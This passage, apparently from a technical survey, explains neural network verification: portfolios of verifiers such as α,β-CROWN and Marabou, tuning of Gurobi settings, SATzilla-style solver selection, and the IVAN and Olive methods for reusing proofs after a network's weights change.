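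The same experiment included a selector that needs much less computation. It used input splitting for ACAS Xu and phase splitting for the image networks, and solved five more queries than phase splitting alone on the same eight cores. This selector chooses a strategy for each query based on one feature, the type of network. Marabou's current rule of ten inputs works similarly.

König made a broader comparison of eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for MNIST digits and 38 for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each network had 100 queries about whether changing every pixel of an image by at most 0.012 could alter its classification. Five verifiers ran on one processor core each and three ran on a GPU, all with default settings and a limit of one hour per query.

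The table covers the ReLU networks without pooling layers, with 2,500 queries for each dataset. The "only" columns give each verifier's marginal contribution, which is the number of queries it solved that no other verifier in its group did.

| Verifier | MNIST solved | Only | CIFAR-10 solved | Only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One processor core* | | | | |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
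| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| At least one of the five | 1,913 | | 972 | |
| *GPU* | | | | |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| At least one of the three | 2,308 | | 2,364 | |

On the MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN solved more queries than either of the other GPU tools, but its marginal contribution was zero because BaDNB and MN-BaB between them solved every query that it did. Marginal contribution can therefore understate how good a solver is when other solvers solve the same queries.

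König also reports the Shapley value, which averages a solver's contribution over every order in which the members could join the portfolio. Three solvers can join in six orders. α,β-CROWN comes first in two of them and adds 2,247 queries. It comes second after BaDNB in one order, adding 1,102, and second after MN-BaB in another, adding 197. It comes last in the remaining two and adds none. Its average is 966, the highest of the three solvers.

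König concludes that the verifiers strongly complement one another. Within each dataset, however, the virtual best solver solved only about 6% more queries than the best single-core verifier and 1% to 3% more than the best GPU verifier. Most of the gain comes from using different verifiers for different datasets. The best single GPU tool for all 5,000 queries is α,β-CROWN, which solved 4,075. Using α,β-CROWN for MNIST and BaDNB for CIFAR-10 would solve 4,579, and the virtual best solver would solve 4,672. A selector that knew only the dataset would therefore close 84% of the gap between α,β-CROWN alone and the virtual best solver.

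Some of this gap is due to software rather than algorithms. BaDNB failed on many MNIST queries because it did not support the network's structure or hit other technical errors. Most of the MNIST queries that Neurify left unsolved involved networks whose images had three dimensions, but Neurify accepts only two or four. A selector can easily avoid such failures, but a better file converter might remove much of the need for a selector.

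The comparison also includes portfolios with the same CPU time as a single solver. VeriNet and nnenum, with half an hour each, solved 1,817 MNIST queries, only 18 more than VeriNet alone in an hour. Neurify and VeriNet solved 963 CIFAR-10 queries, 48 more than Neurify alone. In both cases, adding a second solver evidently more than made up for the queries the first solver missed by running for half as long.

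The best members of a portfolio can change with the size of the input region, and a solver with a mediocre total can be the most valuable addition. König repeated the MNIST tests with nine limits on the pixel changes, from 0.004 to 0.04, for 22,500 queries in all. Marabou solved 9,457 queries and VeriNet 15,800, but Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of the single-core tools, 784 against VeriNet's 411, and its share grew as the limit increased.

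Single-core tools could also contribute to a portfolio with GPU tools when both had the same budget. At the cloud prices König used, the GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour as the ordinary one, so the GPU tools had a time limit of about 77 seconds. On the same 22,500 queries, α,β-CROWN still solved the most (18,907), but Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of all eight tools. König considers this comparison only illustrative because it depends on the choice of machines and their prices.

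### Building a portfolio from one solver's settings

A portfolio can also combine different settings of the same solver. König, Hoos and van Rijn applied this idea in 2022 to MIPVerify and Venus, two verifiers that translate a query into a mixed-integer linear program. In such a program, the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Here, a 0-or-1 variable represents the phase of an unstable neuron. Both verifiers pass the program to Gurobi, which earlier studies had used with its default settings.

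König describes the experiments, which tuned 62 of Gurobi's parameters. No single setting significantly improved the average CPU time. One setting could be 500 times as fast as the default on one query and time out on another that the default solved. The researchers therefore built portfolios with a method called Hydra, which works as follows:

1. Start with an empty portfolio.
2. Search for the setting that would improve the portfolio most on a set of training queries.
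3. Add that setting and repeat.

Hydra scores a candidate using the faster of the candidate's time and the current portfolio's time on each query. In the example of X, Y and Z, Hydra would add Z first because it has the lowest total. Adding X would then reduce the total of the fastest times from 300 to 180 seconds, and adding Y would reduce it to 155, so Hydra would add Y next, although Y is the slowest of the three on its own.

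Trying every setting is impossible, so a program called SMAC does the search in step 2. It fits a statistical model to the running times measured so far and uses the model to decide which settings to try next. Hydra ran for four rounds, each with two 24-hour SMAC searches, so each portfolio took 192 hours to train. The researchers then dropped any setting that did not help on a separate set of validation queries. The final portfolios used two or four cores, with one setting on each.

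Each MNIST network had 184 queries for training and validation and 9,816 for testing. All methods compared on a given tool and network had the same CPU time limit per query. The PAR10 score is the average CPU time, counting each timeout as ten times the limit and excluding queries that every method failed to solve.

| Verifier and network | Gurobi settings | Cores | Timeouts | PAR10 (CPU s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
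| MIPVerify, robust MNIST classifier | default | 32 | 21.29% | 39,772 |
| MIPVerify, robust MNIST classifier | default | 4 | 17.74% | 22,065 |
| MIPVerify, robust MNIST classifier | default | 1 | 17.66% | 20,117 |
| MIPVerify, robust MNIST classifier | portfolio | 4 | 14.96% | 8,478 |
| MIPVerify, second MNIST classifier | default | 1 | 1.57% | 2,969 |
| MIPVerify, second MNIST classifier | portfolio | 2 | 1.38% | 1,844 |
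| Venus, robust MNIST classifier | default | 1 | 9.76% | 6,534 |
| Venus, robust MNIST classifier | portfolio | 2 | 6.10% | 636 |
| Venus, second MNIST classifier | default | 2 | 1.63% | 1,975 |
| Venus, second MNIST classifier | portfolio | 2 | 0.58% | 272 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | default | 2 | 1.75% | 1,314 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | portfolio | 2 | 1.17% | 443 |

The portfolios had fewer timeouts in every case. König reports that they reduced CPU time by factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. The factor of 4.7 is relative to the default on 32 cores, which was the worst of the three. Relative to the default on one core, the factor is 2.4.

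Timeout penalties also dominate the scores. On the robust classifier, the MIPVerify portfolio solved 378 queries that the single-core default did not, and the default solved 108 that the portfolio did not. If each of these timeouts counts as 384,000 CPU seconds, they make up more than four-fifths of the default's score and over half of the portfolio's. Without them, the two averages are roughly equal, so the portfolio's advantage on this classifier came mainly from solving more queries.

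The ACAS Xu result depends on a single query, which the portfolio solved and the default did not. The penalty of 144,000 CPU seconds for that query adds about 850 to the default's average over some 170 queries, which is nearly all of the 871 difference between the two scores. For Venus on the robust classifier, the portfolio was faster even without the penalties, averaging about 410 CPU seconds compared with 730 for the default. Part of this gain may come from turning off some of Venus's own techniques, which the researchers did so that they could tune the corresponding ones in Gurobi.

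### Learning which solver to run

A selector avoids running every solver in the portfolio, but it must predict which will be fastest. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a selector for Boolean satisfiability problems. An earlier version won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition.

SATzilla does most of its work before it receives a problem to solve. Its developers collect representative problems, and solvers that tend to be slow on different problems. They time every solver on every training problem and compute each problem's features, which are numbers that describe the problem and may indicate how hard it is. For each solver, SATzilla then fits a formula that predicts the logarithm of the running time from the features. The logarithm is useful because running times vary widely. On this scale, predicting 2 seconds for a run that takes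 1 second is as large an error as predicting 2,000 seconds for a run that takes 1,000.

The formula is a weighted sum of selected features and products of pairs of features. If the matrix Φ contains these values for the training problems and the vector y contains the logarithms of the measured times, the weights are

w = (δI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a small constant δ, set to 0.001, that discourages very large weights. SATzilla also tests which solvers to keep, because an imperfect predictor can do better with fewer options.

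For a new problem, SATzilla goes through the following steps:

1. Run one or more "pre-solvers" briefly, in case the problem is easy.
2. Compute the features. If this fails or takes too long, run a backup solver chosen in advance.
3. Predict each solver's running time and run the one with the lowest prediction.
4. If that solver crashes, run the next best.

The pre-solvers matter because features take time to compute. Lindauer and colleagues note that on some industrial satisfiability problems, computing certain features can take more than half of the total time budget. A neural network verifier might get some features with almost no extra computation, since its first bounding pass already shows how many neurons are unstable.

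König considers designing such features a separate research project. The portfolios of Gurobi settings ran in parallel partly because a selector would have needed a lot of training data and could still have chosen badly. The results above suggest some features to start with. The number of inputs helps to decide between input and phase splitting, the dataset helps to decide between BaDNB and α,β-CROWN, and the size of the allowed change affects how much Marabou can contribute.

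The possible gain varies by field. In the 13 problem collections of the 2015 selection competition, the virtual best solver was between 10 and 413 times as good as the single best solver, excluding problems that no solver could handle. Most of these collections came from Boolean satisfiability, which has many very different solvers.

### When one solver leads on most queries

A portfolio gains little if one solver is the fastest on almost every query. The virtual best solver is then hardly better than that solver alone, and the cores running the other members would be more useful on other queries. König found this pattern among the GPU tools in the 2022 competition. α,β-CROWN solved the most queries in all three categories, and removing either MN-BaB or VeriNet from the set of tools would not have reduced the number of queries solved.

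The result changes when the analysis includes tools that run on ordinary processors. In the category for convolutional and residual networks, α,β-CROWN solved 312 queries and Marabou solved 122, including 36 that no other tool solved. Adding Marabou to α,β-CROWN would therefore have increased the number solved by at least 36, or about 12%.

König attributes the difference between the competition and the larger study mainly to the choice of networks. The competition tested the robustness of 17 image classification networks, while the study used 79. Competition teams can also tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance, whereas König used default settings. People who use verifiers without tuning them may therefore gain more from a portfolio than the competition results suggest.

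The 2026 results show that a portfolio could gain only so much. Three tools had a perfect score on ACAS Xu, so a portfolio containing any of them can save time there but cannot solve more queries. On the six robust image classifiers, a second solver that answered every query α,β-CROWN left unanswered would raise the number answered by only 5.3%. The effect on running time could be larger, because each unanswered query used the full time limit, for a total of almost 35 days if run one after another. A user could first run α,β-CROWN alone and start a second solver only if a query is still open after, say, 100 seconds. The second solver would then use no CPU time on queries that α,β-CROWN answers quickly.

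## Reusing the search tree after a network is updated: IVAN

Splitting and portfolios start every query from scratch, even if the solver has just proved the same property for a nearly identical network. Such networks are common because engineers round a network's weights to make it run faster, set some of them to zero, or train the network a little further to correct its mistakes. IVAN, a tool built by Ugare and colleagues, starts from the search tree of the earlier proof instead of repeating the whole search.

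### What survives a change of weights

A proof by branch and bound consists of a tree of splits and a bound at each leaf. The bounds depend on the weights, so they may not hold for a changed network. The two phases of a ReLU split still cover every input, because the value entering the neuron is either negative or not, whatever the weights are.

The toy network from the first section shows both effects. Its proof split on the phase of the neuron a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and derived y ≥ −4 in both leaves, which ruled out the forbidden outputs y ≤ −5. Suppose an update raises the weight on x₁ in this neuron and changes nothing else. The table gives the lower bound on y in each old leaf, recomputed with the new weight.

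| Weight on x₁ | Bound, a inactive | Bound, a active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | −4 | −4 | UNSAT |
| 1.2 | −4 | −4.73 | UNSAT |
| 1.4 | −4 | −5.37 | UNSAT after one more split |
| 1.5 | −4 | −5.67 | SAT |

With a weight of 1.5, the input (2, 2) gives y = −5, so anyone who relied on the old proof would certify a network that violates the property. At 1.2 the property still holds, but part of the old proof fails because it assumed that b is always zero when a is active, and b can now be as large as 1/3. Bounding the two leaves of the old split again is still enough to prove the property. At 1.4 the second leaf needs a further split on b, which gives y ≥ −4.8 if b is inactive and y ≥ −1.37 if it is active.

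### Why the method is sound and complete

Closing all the old leaves on the new network proves UNSAT because every input x in the query's region falls in one of them. When the new network runs on x, the value entering the neuron at each split determines which child contains x, so the path from the root of the old tree ends at a leaf that contains x. If the solver has bounded that leaf with the new weights and excluded a violation, x does not violate the property.

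Ugare and colleagues prove by induction on the tree that its leaves always cover the query. With the new weights, x may fall in a different leaf than before, but the solver still covers it because it checks every leaf. Some old leaves may contain no inputs on the new network, which requires an extra bounding call but is otherwise harmless.

Bounding the old leaves once is not a complete method, as the weight of 1.4 shows. IVAN therefore splits any leaf that it can't settle and continues with ordinary branch and bound. Each new split fixes a neuron that is still free on that branch, so a network with k ReLU neurons allows at most k splits per branch, and the search must end. In the worst case, the leaves fix every neuron, and a linear program can decide each one exactly.

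Both arguments require the two networks to have the same architecture, since a split on "neuron 8" can't be applied to a network without that neuron. The completeness argument also requires an activation function that becomes linear after a split, as ReLU does. For smooth functions such as tanh, splitting tightens the bounds but can't guarantee an answer.

### Nine bounding calls, then five, then three

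Ugare and colleagues illustrate IVAN with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1, four ReLU neurons (r₁ to r₄) and one output. The property is that the output plus 14 is never negative. On the original network, the lower bound at the root is −7, so the solver splits on r₁ and eventually closes a tree with four splits and five leaves.

The updated network has slightly different weights. A search from scratch builds the same tree again and needs nine bounding calls. IVAN's developers compare this with three ways to use the old proof:

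- Reuse starts from the five old leaves. All of them close on the new network, so five calls are enough.
- Reordering starts from the root but changes the order of the splits. It puts r₄ first and r₁ last, because r₁ had achieved little in the old proof. The new tree has five nodes and needs five calls.
- The full method removes the weak split on r₁ from the old tree and then starts from the leaves that remain. This leaves three leaves, and all of them close.

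To remove the split on r₁, IVAN keeps the subtree below one of its two children, attaches it directly to the root, and discards the two leaves below the other child. Each of the three remaining leaves now covers both phases of r₁ and is therefore larger than before, so the solver must check whether it closes, and in this example all three do.

### Counting the calls

The number of bounding calls follows from the sizes of two trees. Let S be the number of nodes in the starting tree and F the number in the final tree. Every split creates two children, so a tree with S nodes has (S − 1)/2 splits and (S + 1)/2 leaves. IVAN bounds every node of the final tree except those that the starting tree had already split. The number of calls is therefore

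F − (S − 1)/2 = F + (1 − S)/2.

The formula agrees with all four counts in the example:

| Method | S | F | New splits | Final leaves | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Reuse | 9 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reordering | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Full method | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

One sentence in the paper gives five splits for the search from scratch, but a tree with nine nodes can only have four, the number the paper gives elsewhere.

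In simpler terms, the number of calls equals the number of new splits plus the number of final leaves. Reuse reduces the number of new splits, and reordering is meant to shrink the final tree.

The formula also shows a limit on the speedup from plain reuse. If a search from scratch would rebuild the old tree exactly, it needs S calls, while reuse needs (S + 1)/2. The speedup is 1.8 for nine nodes and approaches 2 as the tree grows. Reuse can also be slower than a search from scratch. If the old tree has 101 nodes but a search of the new network would need only 31, reuse has to bound at least 51 leaves, so it makes at least 20 more calls.

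These comparisons assume that every bounding call takes the same time and that choosing a split takes almost none. They also apply only to UNSAT answers.

### Scoring the old splits

IVAN needs a measure of how useful each old split was. Let L(n) be the lower bound that the solver computed at node n of the original tree. If a split on neuron r divided n into n₁ and n₂, its improvement score is

I(n, r) = min(L(n₁) − L(n), L(n₂) − L(n)).

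The score is the smaller of the two improvements. If a node has a lower bound of −7, a split that gives its children bounds of −4 and −3 has a score of 3. A split that gives −6.995 and −1 has a score of 0.005, because one child is almost as hard as the original node.

The solver may have split on the same neuron in several places, so IVAN averages the scores over all of them. If O(r) is this average and H(n, r) is the ordinary heuristic's score for splitting node n on r, the revised score is

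λH(n, r) + (1 − λ)(O(r) − θ).

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the ordinary heuristic. The second term raises the scores of neurons whose average improvement is above a constant threshold θ and lowers the scores of those below it.

Suppose λ = 0.25 and θ = 0.01, and one neuron has a heuristic score of 0.8 and an average improvement of 0.005, while another has a score of 0.5 and an average improvement of 0.3. The ordinary heuristic would choose the first neuron. IVAN chooses the second because their revised scores are 0.20 and 0.34.

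Working down from the root, IVAN removes a split if its improvement score is below the same threshold θ. It keeps the child whose bound is closest to the parent's, together with everything below that child. In the example with bounds of −6.995 and −1, it keeps the child with −6.995. That child is nearly the same problem as its parent, so the splits that solved it will probably suit the parent too. The algorithm copies the kept child's split without checking its score, so if two weak splits follow one another, it removes only the first.

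Removing splits can't make an answer wrong. Each remaining split keeps both phases, so the leaves of the smaller tree cover every input. If a removed split was needed, some leaves will fail to close and IVAN will have to split them again.

Ugare and colleagues chose λ and θ with an automatic tuning program. On one MNIST network, reordering alone was fastest with λ = 0.25 and θ = 0.01. It gave no speedup with θ = 0, probably because an extra constraint rarely makes a bound worse, so average improvements almost never fall below that threshold and almost nothing is penalised. The full method was less sensitive to these settings and still achieved a speedup of about 2.5 with θ = 0.

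### How far the last layer can change

For updates that change only the weights of the last layer, Ugare and colleagues prove a limit within which the old tree is certain to work. Write the property as cᵀy ≥ 0, where y is the output vector and c a fixed vector. If the property says that the score for "3" is at least the score for "8", for example, c has a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere. The limit depends on three numbers:

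- L is the lowest bound on cᵀy over all leaves of the old tree.
- η is the greatest length that the vector entering the last layer can have, according to the solver's bounds.
- δ is the size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights.

The old tree proves the property for the new network exactly when it did so for the old one, provided that

δ ≤ |L| / (‖c‖η).

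The idea behind the proof is that a change of size δ can move the output vector by at most δη, and so cᵀy by at most ‖c‖δη. If this is no more than the old margin |L|, the bound can't change sign.

For example, let L be 2 and η be 10. In a comparison of two digits, c has length √2, so δ can be at most 0.14. If the last layer has 2,560 weights and all of them change equally, each can change by at most about 0.003. A single leaf with a bound close to zero would make the limit far smaller, because L is the lowest bound in the tree.

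Ugare and colleagues use this result to show that reuse needs only one call for each old leaf. If the old tree proved the property and δ is within the limit, even these calls are unnecessary, because the theorem implies that the property holds for the new network. An engineer would only have to compute δ and compare it with the limit.

The theorem covers few of the updates that IVAN is meant for. It allows changes only to the last layer's weights, not its constant terms, while rounding a network's weights normally changes every layer. It applies to plain reuse, not to a tree after IVAN has removed splits. The proof also assumes looser bounds on each ReLU than those used in the experiments. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the old tree helps after a realistic update.

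### The quantised networks

The main experiments used quantisation, which stores each weight as a whole number multiplied by a common scale. In 8-bit quantisation, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so if the largest weight is 1.27, the scale is 0.01 and a weight of 0.314 becomes 0.31. With 16 bits, the scale for the same range is about 0.00004, so the weights hardly change.

Ugare and colleagues produced ten quantised networks from five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons, two for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. They tested whether small changes to an image's pixels could alter its classification, using 56 to 100 images per network and 768 queries in total. The baseline used the same bounding method and ordinary heuristic as IVAN but searched from scratch. Both ran on a 64-core machine.

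The table shows the baseline's total time divided by each method's total time, over the queries that the baseline solved. The last column shows how many additional queries the full method solved.

| Network | Bits | Reuse | Reordering | Full method | Extra solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 16 | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 | 0 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 8 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 | 0 |
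| MNIST, convolutional | 16 | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 | 2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 8 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16 | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 8 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 16 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 16 | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 8 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1 |

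The full method was faster than the baseline on every network and faster than either technique alone on all but one. Its geometric mean speedup is 2.9 for 16 bits and 1.6 for 8 bits, which is consistent with smaller changes leaving more of the old proof intact.

Plain reuse contributed surprisingly little, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.3 over the ten rows, compared with 1.7 for reordering. Knowing which splits had worked evidently helped more than keeping the tree itself. On the wide CIFAR-10 network with 8 bits, plain reuse had a speedup of 0.75, so the search took a third longer than starting from scratch. The cost formula suggests that this is because reuse commits the solver to every old leaf, including those from poor splits. The speedup of 2.51 in the first row is above the limit of 2 for plain reuse, so at least one of the assumptions behind that limit did not hold there. For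 example, the baseline may have built a larger tree for the quantised network than for the original, or its calls may have taken longer on average.

Ugare and colleagues report an overall geometric mean of 2.4 for these classifiers. The ten values for the full method have a geometric mean of 2.2, so the 2.4 is probably an average over something else.

### Where the speedup comes from

None of these averages describes a typical query. On the fully connected MNIST network with 16 bits, IVAN's speedup was below 1.2 on 83 of the 100 queries. These 83 were easy for both methods, and IVAN needed only 16 seconds in total for them.

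The size of the old tree explains most of the difference. For the same network, the table separates the 98 queries that both methods solved.

| Old tree | Queries | Baseline (s) | IVAN (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 nodes | 86 | 19.1 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| More than 5 nodes | 12 | 160.4 | 22.8 | 7.0 |

The 12 harder queries took 89% of the baseline's time. Across all ten quantised networks, the baseline solved 660 queries, only 64 of which had old trees with more than five nodes. The evidence for large savings therefore comes from fewer than a tenth of the solved queries.

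The best case, a speedup of 43, is one of those 12. The baseline took 75.54 seconds and IVAN took 1.73. Removing weak splits had reduced the old tree from 345 nodes to 27, of which 14 are leaves. (The paper gives 28, but a tree with 14 leaves has 27 nodes.) If the baseline made 345 calls and IVAN made 14, the number of calls fell by a factor of about 25, and the rest of the speedup came from shorter calls or from not having to choose new splits. Without this query, the speedup on that network falls from about 4.4 to 2.7.

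With 8 bits, the savings on hard queries were smaller. On five of the harder queries for the same MNIST network, IVAN reduced the number of bounding calls from 401 to 118 and the time from 130.6 to 40.3 seconds, a 3.2x speedup.

### Three averages for ACAS Xu

IVAN also works with input splitting. Cutting an input's range at its midpoint doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the leaves of an old tree cover the input region for any network with the same inputs. Ugare and colleagues tested this on quantised ACAS Xu networks, with the verifier RefineZono as the baseline.

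IVAN's reported speedup for ACAS Xu is 9.5 with 16 bits and 3.1 with 8 bits, with an overall geometric mean of 3.8. The 3.8 can't be the geometric mean of the other two figures, which is 5.4.

The figures probably summarise the queries in different ways. With 16 bits, the baseline took 305 seconds in total on the queries with trees of more than five nodes, and IVAN took 32. Dividing these gives 9.5, so this speedup appears to be a ratio of total times, which depends mostly on the slowest queries. IVAN helps most on slow queries, so a geometric mean over individual queries would be lower and could well be 3.8. Ugare and colleagues don't define the average precisely enough to confirm this. The 9.5 and 3.1 figures are more relevant to someone who wants to verify a whole batch of ACAS Xu queries.

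The trees in this test were large, averaging 285 nodes for the baseline with 16 bits. A speedup of 9.5 is far more than plain reuse could give under the cost formula, so most of it presumably came from better splits.

### Random changes to the weights

To find out when reusing the old tree stops helping, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10% and ran 100 queries for each network. The table gives the average speedups.

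| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

IVAN was faster than the baseline on all five networks after a 2% change, but slower on four of them after a 10% change. On the convolutional MNIST network, it took almost twice as long as the baseline after a change of only 5%.

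Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% test changes a network more than quantisation or fine-tuning usually does. A rough calculation supports this for quantisation. If the scale fits the largest weight, 8-bit rounding moves a weight by at most 0.4% of that largest weight, although a very small weight can change by much more relative to its own size. The test does show that a user can't reuse old trees indefinitely. After several rounds of further training, the accumulated changes could make IVAN slower, and running a new search and saving its tree would then be better.

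### How strong the baseline was

For the image classifiers, IVAN and the baseline use the same bounding method, so the comparison isolates the effect of reusing the old proof. It doesn't show how IVAN compares with the fastest verifiers. The bounding method uses Gurobi to solve a linear program for each subproblem on CPUs, an approach that GPU-based verifiers had already moved away from by 2020.

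The results also leave out the 108 of 768 queries that the baseline failed to solve. IVAN solved 13 of them and never ran out of time on a query that the baseline solved, so leaving them out probably understates its advantage, though it is hard to tell by how much. On the convolutional MNIST network with 16 bits, IVAN solved two of these 13 queries in 90.6 and 95.8 seconds, just inside the 100-second limit, but the baseline might have needed 101 seconds or several hours. Neither method solved the other 95 queries, so the experiment shows little about the hardest ones.

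The reported speedups also apply only if someone has already verified the original network. Suppose a search from scratch takes 100 seconds on either network, and IVAN has a speedup of 2.4 on the second. Verifying both networks then takes about 142 seconds with IVAN and 200 without it. If only the quantised network will be used, verifying it from scratch is faster, at 100 seconds, because the original network needs no proof. IVAN is most useful when a team needs both proofs or has many versions of one network to check.

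### Would it help a GPU-based verifier?

Unlike IVAN's baseline, α,β-CROWN bounds subproblems in large batches and without linear programs. On such a verifier, reducing 345 bounding calls to 14 might save little time, because a GPU may take about as long to bound a batch of 14 subproblems as a batch of 173.

The number of batches could matter more. A search from scratch has to bound each node before splitting it, so it needs at least one batch per level of the tree. A tree with 345 nodes has 173 leaves and at least nine levels. If the solver reuses the old tree, it could bound all 173 leaves in one batch. Plain reuse, which was the weaker technique on ordinary processors, might therefore do relatively well on a GPU.

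Tighter bounds, by contrast, would make IVAN less useful. The solver would need fewer splits, so more of its queries would have trees of at most five nodes, where IVAN gained almost nothing. IVAN would then help mainly on larger networks or harder properties than those in the 2023 experiments.

There seems to be no published test of tree reuse on α,β-CROWN. In 2025, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* still described combining incremental verification with techniques for searching from scratch as an open question. A project at POSTECH in South Korea aims to add incremental verification to leading branch-and-bound tools with few changes to their code. In October 2025, its page, *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, still described parts of the method as unfinished.

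*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, which uses the old tree to estimate which subproblems are most likely to contain a violation and explores those first. On 1,445 queries from 15 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Olive did better than IVAN when a violation existed and about as well when the property held.

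## Other ways to carry a proof over to a changed network

Besides the search tree, a solver can save a search order from an old proof, bounds on the values in a hidden layer, or findings about a simplified version of the network. Each needs a different check before it can support an answer about the new network.

| Saved from the old proof | What the new answer depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
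| Order of search | bounding every old leaf with the new weights, unless a violation turns up first | Olive |
| Hidden-layer bounds | checking the layers before and after the stored bounds with the new weights | FANC |
| Findings about a simplified network | a proof that any violation in the new network would also appear in the simplified one | residual reasoning |

### Ranking the old leaves

Search order matters mainly on SAT queries, because the solver can stop at the first violation it finds. Olive, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, uses the old proof to guess which leaf contains a violation.

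Olive ranks leaves by their depth and by the bounds from the old search. A deep leaf is suspicious because the old search failed to settle any of the subproblems above it. Bounds are also tighter at greater depth, so an apparent violation there is more likely to be real. The lower bound p measures how far a leaf is from a violation. A positive p closes the leaf, but if p is just above zero, a small change to the weights could make it negative.

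The greedy version of Olive takes the deepest leaf first and breaks ties by lowest p. Suppose leaf A has depth 2 and p = 0.1, B has depth 5 and p = 0.9, and C has depth 5 and p = 0.3. The order is C, B, A. If C doesn't close on the new network, Olive splits it, and the children go to the front because they are deeper. The search therefore stays below C until that branch is settled, even if the violation is in A.

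The balanced version avoids this by treating the leaves like slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler has to divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that are still largely untested. Olive gives each leaf the score

R + c√(2 ln T / n),

where R is a reward for how promising the leaf looks, n is the number of subproblems examined in its subtree, and T is the sum of n over all leaves tried so far. The constant c is 0.2 by default. If one leaf has a reward of 0.6 after 20 subproblems and another has 0.5 after 2, their scores are 0.71 and 0.85, so Olive continues with the less explored leaf. It uses the same formula to choose between branches below a leaf.

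For an open subproblem at depth d, the reward is

σd/K + (1 − σ)p/p_min,

where K is the number of neurons, p_min is the lowest bound in the old tree and σ is 0.5 by default. In a network with 4,582 neurons, a depth of 20 adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so the bound decides almost everything. In a test on 375 queries, Zhang and colleagues report an average speedup over IVAN of 5.3 with depth alone and 7.7 with the bound alone. The values of σ they list for these two settings are the wrong way round for their formula, so it is unclear which one helped more.

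Both versions are sound for the same reason as IVAN, since Olive answers UNSAT only after closing every old leaf with the new weights.

An old SAT answer can also guide the new search. In *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) start in the leaf that contained the old violation. If the new network has no violation there, they try the leaves that the old search never settled, and finally those it proved UNSAT. In their small example, the solver finds a new violation in the old leaf after one linear programming step. They expect the benefit to depend on the size of the change to the network.

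### Olive on SAT and UNSAT queries

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 15 altered versions of five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. They made each version either by quantising the weights to 8 bits or by weight pruning, which sets a percentage of the weights to zero. The table shows average speedups over running branch and bound from scratch for 12 of the 15 networks.

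| Original network | Change | IVAN | Olive, greedy | Olive, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 neurons | 8-bit | 3.59 | 3.28 | 2.51 |
| MNIST, 512 neurons | 7% zero | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| MNIST, 512 neurons | 12% zero | 2.31 | 34.89 | 35.98 |
| MNIST, 1,024 neurons | 8-bit | 1.78 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| MNIST, 1,024 neurons | 7% zero | 1.59 | 2.16 | 2.18 |
| MNIST, 1,024 neurons | 12% zero | 2.92 | 14.74 | 14.99 |
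| CIFAR-10, base | 0.1% zero | 1.74 | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 3% zero | 1.77 | 2.31 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.1% zero | 1.98 | 5.82 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1% zero | 1.74 | 7.51 | 7.34 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.1% zero | 1.91 | 3.19 | 3.21 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3% zero | 1.88 | 2.79 | 2.78 |

Two of the missing rows, for the base and deep networks with 1% of weights set to zero, are similar to their neighbours. The third, for the wide network with 3% set to zero, has the same published values for IVAN and Olive as the deep network, which is probably a copying error.

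These averages combine SAT and UNSAT queries. Zhang and colleagues separate them only in plots of the speedup over IVAN. The speedup was mostly around 1 on UNSAT queries, but Olive was clearly faster on SAT queries for all five original architectures. The largest speedup on a single query was more than 400. The two versions of Olive performed about equally on most networks, so the greedy version's tendency to stay in one branch seems to have mattered little.

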